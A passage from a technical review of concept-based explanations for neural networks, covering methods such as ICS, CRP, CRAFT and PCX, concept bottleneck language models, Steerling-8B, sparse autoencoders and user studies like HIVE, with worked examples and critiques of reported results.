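the drop in the output after a step of length $\lambda$ away from the concept. This is easy to compute and to explain, but the user has to choose $\lambda$.

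Averaging the ICS over many images gives a global explanation. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on data where they knew which concepts mattered. In the experiment with red and green bars, where plain TCAV had made colour look significant, the ICS for colour was close to zero. The ICS for orientation was close to 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

They also used an existing dataset of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, and trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. For each concept, they took its score in the network trained to recognise it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. With plain TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. But irrelevant concepts typically scored either 0 or 1, depending on the CAV. Average ICS consistently gave irrelevant concepts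 scores near zero and relevant ones positive scores.

This is good evidence that averaging sizes works better than counting signs, although the differences can't be compared because the two kinds of score have different scales. Both datasets kept relevant and irrelevant features independent of each other, so the tests don't show how ICS handles a concept that usually accompanies the true cause. ICS also needs many concept pictures. When the researchers cut the number of pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the bar experiment, the difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45% to 15%.

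For photographs of basketball games, plain TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey the same score of 1. It also gave high scores to the players' perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91). Average ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. This ranking fits the training images for the class, many of which show only a ball. The average ICS scores for gender and race did not differ from those of random directions, but Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

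With a fixed baseline, reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors in ICS, so "striped" and "not striped" get the same score. A positive score can therefore mean either that the presence of stripes helped or that their absence did, and a reader can distinguish the two only by the sign of the first factor.

The scores also do not generally add up to the change in the output. For the last layer of a two-class network with weights $w$ and a baseline at probability 0.5, a concept's ICS is $\cos^2\varphi$ times the change in probability, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$. A CAV for "striped" that points along $w$ gets 100% of the change, and a CAV for "zebra-like" that has a cosine of 0.8 with $w$ gets another 64%, for a total of 164%. The shares add up to 100% only if the concept directions are at right angles to each other and together cover everything that affects the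 output.

### Following one channel back to the pixels

ICS measures how much a concept contributed but does not locate it in the image. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, does both. It needs no concept pictures because it treats each channel of the network as a concept.

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with a class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the input $z_j$ of unit $j$, it receives

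$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

of that unit's relevance $R_j$. A unit with a relevance of 3 and inputs of 4 and 2 passes 2 points to the first input and 1 to the second. No relevance is lost, so the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

An ordinary heat map combines the relevance from all channels. CRP selects one channel in one layer, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The resulting map shows only the pixels that mattered through this channel, and its values sum to the channel's contribution to the class score. In the flicker photograph, for example, a "red spot" channel was relevant at the tail feathers as well as the head.

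Achtibat and colleagues show what a channel represents by collecting the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction, instead of those that activate it most. For example, an ordinary heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. They identified the channels responsible by restricting the relevance scores to this band. Judging by the images that most activated them, these channels seemed to detect white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant showed that the network mainly used them to detect written characters.

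The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. The researchers infer that the network also works on safes without watermarks. One photograph is weak evidence for this, and repeating the test on many safes would support the conclusion better.

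Achtibat and colleagues then moved from the single image to the whole model by looking for other classes in which one of the watermark channels was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in the training images for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, which are legitimate evidence. Deleting the channel would remove a false cue from some classes and a useful one from others, so they suggest correcting it class by class.

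A channel can also count for one class and against another. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons or keys. Those for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the opposite. A global explanation that lists only which channels are active would merge them into a single "button" concept and would not show how the network distinguishes the two devices.

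Activation is even less informative when an image contains several objects. In a picture of a horse jumping a hurdle, for example, the most active channels may respond to the rider. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts CRP to networks that locate objects. Tracing relevance from the horse alone revealed a "vertical bar" channel that responded to the hurdle, so the network was using the background to find the horse.

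Dividing by $z_j$ can produce very large relevance scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs are 101 and −100, a unit with a relevance of 1 passes on 101 and −100 points, although its effect is tiny. A common remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the magnitude of $z_j$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the inputs receive 50.5 and −50 points, and half of the unit's relevance disappears. An explanation that uses this rule should include the amount of relevance lost.

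### Finding a class's concept in one image

CRAFT instead builds a concept dictionary for a whole class first, then looks for those concepts in a single image. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

For a new image with activations $a$, CRAFT keeps the dictionary $V$ fixed and finds the non-negative weights $u$ that reconstruct the activations best:

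$$\min_{u\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert a-uV\rVert^2.$$

The weight $u_j$ measures how strongly concept $j$ is present. To locate the concept, one can hide each region of the image in turn, solve the problem again, and record how much $u_j$ changes.

Suppose the dictionary contains "wheel" as $(1,0)$ and "asphalt" as $(1,1)$. An image with activations $(3,1)$ has weights of 2 for "wheel" and 1 for "asphalt". If hiding the lower left corner changes the activations to $(1,1)$, the weight of "wheel" falls to 0 while that of "asphalt" stays at 1, so the wheel is in that corner.

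Fel and colleagues also make gradient-based maps possible. The weights come from an iterative solver, so their gradients are awkward to compute directly. The researchers instead differentiate the known optimality conditions that the solution must satisfy, which gives the change in $u_j$ for a small change in the activations. The chain rule then extends this result to the pixels.

The map shows which pixels made the network detect the concept, but not whether the concept affected this decision. CRAFT's Sobol indices measure a concept's importance, but only for the class as a whole. Tree trunks can be important for recognising chain saws in general, even if a particular photograph contains no trunk or contains one that did not affect the decision. A local explanation therefore also needs the concept's importance for this image. *A Holistic Approach* calculates it by applying ordinary attribution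 methods to the concept weights instead of the pixels.

### When the average describes no image

Suppose that a network recognises half of the images of a class by concept A and the other half by concept B.

| Images | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second half | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The average gives the correct class score, but it doesn't describe any individual image. Removing A would make half of the images lose all 4 points and leave the other half unchanged. From the average, a reader would instead conclude that the network combines A and B, and that every image would lose 2 points without A. A network that did use both concepts in every image would have the same average.

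Averaging over images can hide a concept whose contributions have opposite signs. If it adds 3 points in half of the images and subtracts 3 in the rest, its average contribution is zero. Averaging can also hide a concept that matters in only a few images. Suppose 900 images depend only on concept A and 100 only on concept B, and each concept contributes 4 points where it is used. The averages are 3.6 and 0.4, so B looks unimportant although it is the only evidence in a tenth of the images.

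Comparing a new case with the average is misleading for the same reason. In the class from the table, an image with contributions of 2 and 2 would seem typical, though the network has never made a decision this way before. Adding a standard deviation to each average would show that the images vary, but not that they form two groups.

*A Holistic Approach* computes concept importance for each image and clusters the results to look for such groups. For "espresso", the groups included foam, latte art, the cup handle and, most often, the coffee in the cup. For "zucchini", they included sliced zucchini, stacked zucchini and the flower. Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden (2024), in *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments*, also use clusters of concept explanations to place individual decisions in a wider context.

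### Typical strategies and unusual cases

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn such clusters into a standard for judging new decisions. For every training image of a class, their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), computes a vector $\nu$ with the relevance of each concept, scaled so that the absolute values add up to one. It then describes the class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

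$$p_k(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

Each centre $\mu_i$ is a prototype, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class. A prototype here is a typical combination of concept contributions, not a part of an image as in ProtoPNet. PCX illustrates each prototype with the closest training image.

A low value of $p_k(\nu)$ means that the network reached its decision in an unusual way. The difference $\nu-\mu_i$ from the nearest prototype then shows which concepts the network relied on more or less than usual. In one photograph that the network classified as a flamingo, the water contributed more than in the prototype and the red colour contributed less. PCX can also use the matrices $\Sigma_i$ to detect unusual combinations of concepts that are individually unremarkable.

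In the example with A and B, two prototypes would lie at $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ before scaling. The image at $(2,2)$ would be 2.8 units from both, so PCX could flag it as unusual, even though it would be the most typical image if measured against a single average.

Dreyer and colleagues found many problems in ImageNet by looking at the prototypes. The class "tiger cat" contained tigers, "passenger car" (a railway carriage) contained buses, and "lacewing" (an insect) contained butterflies with a similar name. Other prototypes revealed features that merely accompany a class, such as fences in front of white wolves and dogs beside tennis balls. A blur concept was relevant for milk cans and Windsor ties because many of their training images had low resolution.

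When "carton" had one prototype, its most characteristic concept was a watermark across the image. A separate group of unusual training images showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". With more prototypes, this group got its own prototype. A typical decision can therefore still rest on the wrong feature, so closeness to a prototype is reassuring only after somebody has checked that prototype.

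A photograph of a sleeping orange cat is another example. The network correctly labelled it "tiger cat", but the most similar of six prototypes showed a tiger, because so many tigers had that label in the training data. The local explanation alone would have shown a sensible stripe concept, and only the comparison with the class revealed that the network had learned it partly from tigers.

PCX can also detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often it ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The table shows averages over three networks and four collections of unfamiliar images.

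| Method | Trained on birds | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 98.0% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| Energy, computed from all class scores | 87.4% | 89.5% | 99.6% |
| Highest class probability | 92.0% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance between activations | 80.8% | 64.7% | 84.3% |

PCX was clearly best for birds, while the energy method was slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of the gap for birds comes from one network, EfficientNet, on which the energy method did no better than guessing for one collection. Without that network, the averages are 98.5% for PCX and 95.7% for energy. A stronger argument for PCX than its detection rate is therefore that it can explain a detection or a miss. For example, it failed to flag a blurry, unrelated picture that a network had classified as a Windsor tie, and the explanation showed that this was because blur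 was typical of that class.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared prototypes based on relevance with prototypes based on activation. They tested how often each kind matched new images to the right one of eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat. Prototypes based on relevance matched 56–71% of images correctly, depending on the network, and those based on activation matched 25–42%. Relevance should have some advantage, because it is calculated for a particular class and therefore contains information about that class.

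The user still has to choose the number of prototypes. Using more prototypes describes the class in greater detail, but the prototypes then change more when the training images change. The covariance matrices also become unreliable when there are few images, which is a problem for the small groups that an average hides.

### Testing whether the two explanations agree

The simplest test is whether the local contributions $c_j(x)$ add up to the output. For a method with a baseline, the unexplained remainder is

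$$r(x)=h_k(a)-h_k(a')-\sum_j c_j(x).$$

With a linear output layer, an explanation that includes every unit leaves no remainder. CRP loses whatever its stabilising rule removes, factorised concepts leave out the part of the activations they fail to reconstruct, and ICS can count overlapping concepts twice. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so the typical magnitude of $r(x)$ across images is a better measure to report than its mean.

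Even when concept contributions add up to the score, they can wrongly predict how the score changes when a concept is removed. Suppose two concepts each have the value 1 and the score is $\max(0,\,s_1+s_2-1)$, which is also 1. Crediting each concept with 0.5 accounts for the whole score, but removing either one lowers the score by 1. If the score is instead the larger of the two values, removing one concept has no effect, while removing both lowers the score to 0. A second test should therefore remove concepts both one at a time and together.

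This second test uses the global explanation to predict the effect of each removal in images that were not used to build that explanation, then compares the predicted and actual effects for each image. In the example with A and B, removing A has an average effect of exactly 2 points, as predicted, but the prediction is wrong by 2 points for every image, so averaging over the class would hide the failure.

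Dreyer and colleagues ran a version of this test on PCX. They found the nearest prototype for each image, zeroed the concepts most relevant to that prototype one by one, and measured how far the class score fell. The score fell further, by about 3% to 17% depending on the network, when the prototypes were based on relevance rather than activation. Using more prototypes per class made a clear difference only when they removed just the top tenth of the concepts. Apparently, a nearby prototype helps identify the few concepts that matter most in an image, while a broader one is good enough for identifying the rest.

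Setting a concept to zero can produce activations that never occur in practice, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen concepts gives a baseline. Replacing a concept's value with its average over other classes is a gentler alternative.

The user should test for differences between subgroups by comparing average contributions between clusters, between correct and incorrect predictions, and between groups defined independently of the explanation, such as photographs from different cameras or hospitals. If the averages differ clearly, each group should have its own global explanation, reported with the group's size. New groups can appear after the model is deployed, so the comparison is worth repeating on recent images.

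## Applying the methods to text and language models

A text classifier or language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A wing cropped out of a photograph still looks like a wing, but a few words cut out of a text may change their meaning. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a sentiment unit that stayed neutral at the word "zero" in a review and became strongly positive at "zero complaints", although "complaints" alone would suggest negative sentiment.

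Language models also differ from image classifiers in their output. An image classifier makes one decision per photograph, whereas a language model usually scores every token in its vocabulary, adds one to the text and repeats the process. A paragraph therefore results from a hundred or more decisions, and changing one changes the input to all later ones.

### Prototypes made of sentences

Prototype models for text are rare. Of the 53 papers in the survey *This looks like what?*, 42 concern images and two concern text, though the survey may miss some text models because it covers only papers from selected venues that cite ProtoPNet. One reason for the rarity is that researchers haven't agreed on what a text prototype should be. A word is often too ambiguous, and a whole document covers too much. One proposal from linguistics, cited in the survey, is that a prototypical sentence should be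 an affirmative statement in the active voice.

ProtoryNet, a text classifier published in 2023, uses prototypes that represent sentences. It stores each prototype as a latent vector and shows it as a similar sentence from the training data. To classify a hotel review, it finds the closest prototype for each sentence in the review. "Our room smelled of smoke" might match "The carpet was dirty", and "We will still come back" might match "I would stay here again". A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, then turns the sequence of matches into a prediction. After training, the method removes prototypes that it rarely uses. ProtoryNet was more accurate than an earlier prototype network for sequences but still less accurate than ordinary networks.

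ProtoryNet's local explanation is the sequence of matches, and its global explanation is the list of prototypes. The effect of a match depends on the sentences before and after it, whereas each prototype in ProtoPNet has a fixed weight for each class. The list alone therefore does not show how ProtoryNet combines its prototypes.

### Concept bottlenecks for classifying text

Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck models for classification and generation. Their classifier works much like the label-free bottlenecks for images. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and obtained between 208 and 476 per dataset. They used a sentence-embedding model instead of CLIP to score the training texts for each concept. Such a model places texts with similar meanings close together.

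Before training, they also "corrected" the scores by setting a concept to zero whenever it belonged to a different class from the text. A positive review that says "overpriced but worth it" is then labeled as not mentioning the price. The unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", so the labels themselves leak information about the class.

| Dataset | Concept model, original scores | Concept model, corrected scores | Ordinary classifier |
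|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (four topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the corrected scores, the model's accuracy is within about half a percentage point of an ordinary classifier's. With the original scores, it is about one to five points lower. The second gap is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using concepts that mean what their names suggest.

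Sun and colleagues also removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, which changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about the price. This suggests that the unit responds to prices, but one would also need to know how many of the other negative reviews complain about prices.

### Feeding concepts into the next token

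For text generation, Sun and colleagues placed a concept layer near the end of the language model Llama 3 8B. As in the hybrid models for images, they included unnamed units alongside the concepts, because a short list of concepts cannot hold all the information needed to write a sentence. The model scores each token in its vocabulary as a classifier would score each class, using a weighted sum of the concepts and the unnamed units.

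If the "sport" unit has an activation of 2 and weights of 1.5 for the token "goal" and −0.5 for "loan", it adds 3 to the score for "goal" and subtracts 1 from the score for "loan". The unnamed units can increase or cancel this difference of 4.

The concepts in this experiment were the classes of each dataset, so the news model's concepts were world, sport, business and technology. These can help explain why a text is about football, but they hardly explain why the model wrote "late goal" instead of "early goal".

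To stop the unnamed units from also encoding the topic, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from them, while training the units to make that classifier's output uninformative. They then tested steering by setting the target concept to 100 and the others to 0, and used another classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to the target class.

| Dataset | Steering success | Steering success without the adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model |
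|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The adversarial training clearly makes the concepts more effective. Perplexity measures how unexpected another language model finds the text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. But with the adversarial training, perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp and rose from 59.2 to 116.2 on SST2, so cleaning up the unnamed units may make the text less fluent.

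An activation of 100 may also be far outside a concept's normal range. The steering results therefore show that the concepts can control the topic but don't measure how much the concepts contribute to ordinary text. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that these models depend on an external language model for their concepts, work only for a specific task, and have their bottleneck in the last layer.

### Steerling-8B

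In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released the weights of Steerling-8B, which uses a much larger concept list. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. For training data, the technical report claims only that the model retrieves similar texts, not that those texts caused the output.

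*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made the concept labels. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages. The researchers clustered about 14 million distinct tags, had a language model name the clusters, and merged near-duplicates. Together with a few labels for tone and similar properties, this gave 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

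These labels apply to passages, while the model needs a score for every token. If $k_t$ is a concept's score at token $t$, training compares the passage label with

$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t),$$

the probability that the concept occurs at least once if the tokens are independent. One token with a score of 0.78 satisfies a positive label as well as 150 tokens with a score of 0.01 each. The labels therefore don't teach the model where in a passage a concept occurs.

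Steerling doesn't write strictly from left to right. It fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 and then moves on to the next block. Before each prediction, a concept module divides the latent vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The $K_i$ are the directions of the named concepts, the $U_j$ are about 100,000 unnamed directions that the model learns, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. A linear layer computes the token scores from the sum, so each concept's contribution to a score can be calculated exactly.

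This exactness does not guarantee that the concept scores are correct. Suppose the named concepts contribute 2 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones 1 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If the named concepts had wrongly received scores of zero, the residual would grow to 2.5 and the total would still be 3.5. The model would write the same token with a different explanation. Editing a concept changes the output only if the residual stays at its old value. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect. The post reports no experiment, but this arithmetic shows that the concern is reasonable.

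The developers try to prevent the problem by randomly dropping the residual during training and by training the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out. They report that the concepts account for 87.6% of the token scores, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. They also calculate it from absolute values, which can hide how much the residual matters. For example, if the two groups of concepts contribute 10 and −9 and the residual contributes 1, the concepts' share is 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

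Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence, but the unnamed concepts were still in place. In tests with smaller models, leaving out the residual reduced performance so much that the developers kept it. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore goes too far in claiming that the module forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

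The names seem reasonable. Eight people rated names for 34 concepts against lists of typical words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But the words came from the labelled passages, so these ratings test the concept list, not what the trained model computes. In a test of the trained model, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

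Steering initially worked less well than expected from the design. The developers added a concept's direction to the activations of a late pretraining checkpoint and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They averaged the scores over 72 concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
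| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it reduced quality, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such changes in the model's training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage. The scores therefore don't describe the final model, but they show that a direction built into a model does not automatically control it.

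Any loss of general ability from the interpretable design is hard to isolate. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares Steerling with models trained with about 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but it is slightly behind both when one test of school mathematics is excluded. LLaDA 8B, which also generates text by filling in masked tokens, averages 61.8 and was trained with about twice as much computation as Steerling.

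These models also differ in their training data. The technical report includes a fairer comparison of smaller models trained with and without the concept module, which shows a small loss in performance that does not grow with scale. Applying this result to a model of Steerling's size is an extrapolation. The developer made all of these measurements, though others can check them using the published weights.

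### Reading and changing one feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way to find concepts in an already trained language model. Each entry in its dictionary, often called a feature, has a direction $d$ and a strength $z_t$ at every token $t$. As with image concepts, if only a linear layer follows, the feature contributes $z_t\,(d\cdot w_y)$ to the score of output token $y$, where $w_y$ contains that token's weights.

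Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 at the word "bank", and $d\cdot w_y$ is 0.5 for "river" and −0.25 for "loan". The feature then adds 2 points to the score of "river" and takes 1 from that of "loan". The local explanation is that the feature is active at "bank" and raises "river" by 3 points relative to "loan". For a feature in an earlier layer, more computations follow, so one has to subtract $z_td$ from the activations, run the rest of the model again and measure the change in the scores. Subtracting from the original activations, instead of from the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

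The global explanation comes from measuring the same feature's activation across a large corpus and collecting texts in which it is moderately or strongly active. These texts show what activates the feature, which can differ from what it promotes. For example, a feature that is active at the word "Dear" may make names more likely. A complete description therefore includes both the texts that activate the feature and the tokens whose scores it raises.

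Removing the feature can test both explanations. Removal at "bank" should reduce the lead of "river" over "loan" by 3 points. In new texts from the corpus, removal should have a similar effect wherever the global description predicts one, and little effect elsewhere. It is best to keep the text fixed at first and compare the scores token by token. If the model writes freely, a single different word can change the rest of the paragraph, and most of the later differences will not be direct effects of the feature.

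If the user already knows which concept to look for, labelled examples are usually a better starting point than an SAE. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *AxBench* (2025). Taking the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it, and SAE features were not competitive at detection or steering. Prompting steered best, as it also did in the early test of Steerling when measured by the harmonic mean. The comparison favours labelled directions because they are fitted to the concept being tested, while an SAE must have learned it without labels.

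### Which findings from images carry over

Concept dictionaries are unstable for text as well as images. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs trained from different random seeds learned different features. Random baselines also did as well as fully trained SAEs on some tests of detecting and editing concepts. Guide Labs has an interest in criticising SAEs because it offers an alternative, but the result about seeds agrees with the one for image networks. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments with concept activation vectors included text, and Bhalla and colleagues found the rings in a language model.

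Leakage also occurs when text is part of the input. In a bottleneck model for news articles with images, Moreau and colleagues found that the concepts that the model predicted worst also leaked the most information about the topic. Concepts that leaked more about the topic tended to share more unintended information with other concepts.

Almost all the evidence on prototypes still comes from images. The consistency scores of Huang and colleagues depend on annotated bird parts, and text has no equally obvious parts to annotate. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression test and the experiment that replaced bird prototypes with cars also used photographs. A test for text could compare "The breakfast was bad" with "The breakfast was not bad", which uses most of the same words, and with "The food in the morning was awful", which uses few of them. A prototype that represents complaints about breakfast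 should match the first and third sentences more strongly than the second.

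## Testing explanations with people

An explanation may not help the people who read it, even when a prototype matches the wing in every photograph or a concept score is free of leakage. Researchers therefore test explanations by giving people tasks, such as recognising concepts, predicting the model's output or spotting its mistakes. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at another.

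### Recognising concepts and prototypes

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of places such as shops and homes. Some participants also got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in the photograph.

| Concepts listed | Share of the image's concepts that people found | Median time per image |
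|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People spent less time on each concept when the list was longer (about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32), so haste may explain part of the decline. Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of them. This matters for concept bottleneck models because simulated interventions usually take their corrections from dataset labels, which assumes that users never overlook a concept.

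Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model's output. Of them, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 32. That number is not a sharp cutoff, though, since recognition was already much worse with 16 concepts than with eight.

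*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether people could recognise a class from its prototypes. Fifteen people saw prototypes and guessed the class from a list of ten. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Yet they rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as totally useful for identifying the class. People can guess a class from one clear patch even if the other patches mean nothing to them, but the model's decision may depend on those other patches.

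*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested whether individual prototypes are clear. It compared six part-prototype models and ACE, which clusters image segments, on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Mechanical Turk workers imagined someone pointing to the marked region and saying "this is a bird because of this part", then decided whether the region was a good patch. They accepted 95% of the prototypes from TesNet, 90% from ProtoTree and 66% from ProtoPNet.

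ProtoTree's high score here is consistent with its low score in the guessing game. A patch can clearly show an animal's ear without revealing which animal it is, and ProtoTree's prototypes belong to branching points in a tree instead of single classes. Patches on the animal also score better on this question, so if a network used the sea to recognise albatrosses, an accurate prototype of the sea would score badly.

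Fel and colleagues tested whether the concepts found by CRAFT, their factorisation method, are coherent. Participants saw five image crops from a class, four showing one concept and one showing another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People with machine learning experience succeeded 70% of the time and others 61%. When CRAFT split the concepts into narrower ones, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the increase among people without that experience was statistically significant. Crops of the same concept evidently share something people can see, although people can find the odd one out without being able to name what the others share.

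### Predicting the model's output

If an explanation conveys how a model works, it should help people predict what the model will do. In the study with scene photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well people could pick the model's output from four classes. The concept groups saw a score for each class, calculated from the concepts they had marked. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class.

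With eight concepts, accuracy was 64.8%, with a standard deviation of 23.9 points. With examples it was 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 30.2. There were 25 people in each group, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.9^2}{25}+\frac{30.2^2}{25}}\approx 7.7\text{ points}.$$

The observed difference of 4.8 points is smaller than its standard error. The data are compatible with anything from an 11-point advantage for examples to a 20-point advantage for concepts. Detecting a true difference of 4.8 points with 80% probability would take about 500 people per group.

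The selection of images also favoured concepts. The researchers used only images for which the true concept labels gave the model's output the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would get the right answer. In ordinary use, the concept formula sometimes disagrees with the model. Participants were also quicker with examples, taking 11.6 seconds per image. Lists of concepts therefore do not seem to have shown an advantage over examples on this task yet.

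Davoodi and colleagues obtained much higher scores for part-prototype models. Their participants saw an image's ten most active prototypes, the regions they matched, the relative strength of each match and a number for each prototype's class. They then guessed which class number the model had chosen.

| Model | Model decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
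| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

These results show that people can follow the final addition, but not that they understand the matches, because a participant could ignore the pictures and pick the class number that appeared most often beside strong matches. ProtoPool is harder to follow because its classes share prototypes, so each prototype came with three class numbers.

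The study also left out images on which the ten prototypes alone would have led to a different decision. For ProtoPool, the top ten prototypes led to the same decision as all 202 on only 12% of bird images, and the top 100 did so on 39%. For most of these decisions, an explanation short enough to read would therefore describe a calculation that leads to a different decision.

### Judging similarity

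Prototype explanations rest on the assumption that the two patches they show look alike to people. Davoodi and colleagues tested this by showing participants two pairs of images, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched, and asking whether the first, the second, both or neither was conceptually similar. Participants judged 43.0% of the pairs from TesNet and 40.4% of those from ProtoPNet to be similar, and the rates for the other four part-prototype models were lower. Participants could predict 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions even though most of its matches did not look similar to people.

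An image can be classified correctly without closely resembling a prototype, because it only has to be closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of other classes. Davoodi and colleagues found that a TesNet with just one prototype for each of seven classes reached about 88% accuracy, even though the prototypes and their matches looked very dissimilar.

The earlier study *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's similarity ratings directly with the models' scores. It found a correlation of only 0.06 for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, where a negative value apparently indicates agreement. Neither was statistically significant, and *HIVE* concluded that people and the model judge similarity differently. But the reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what these correlations would give with only ten data points,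 so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. The low acceptance rates in the later study are better evidence that people and models judge similarity differently.

### Trusting wrong predictions

HIVE is a set of tasks for comparing kinds of explanation. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people for each combination of method and task. In the agreement task, participants saw a bird, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

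| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet heat maps | 75.6% | 57.6% |

The difference between the columns measures how well people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. It was about 20 points for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoTree. Participants probably didn't do poorly with ProtoTree because they misunderstood decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree.

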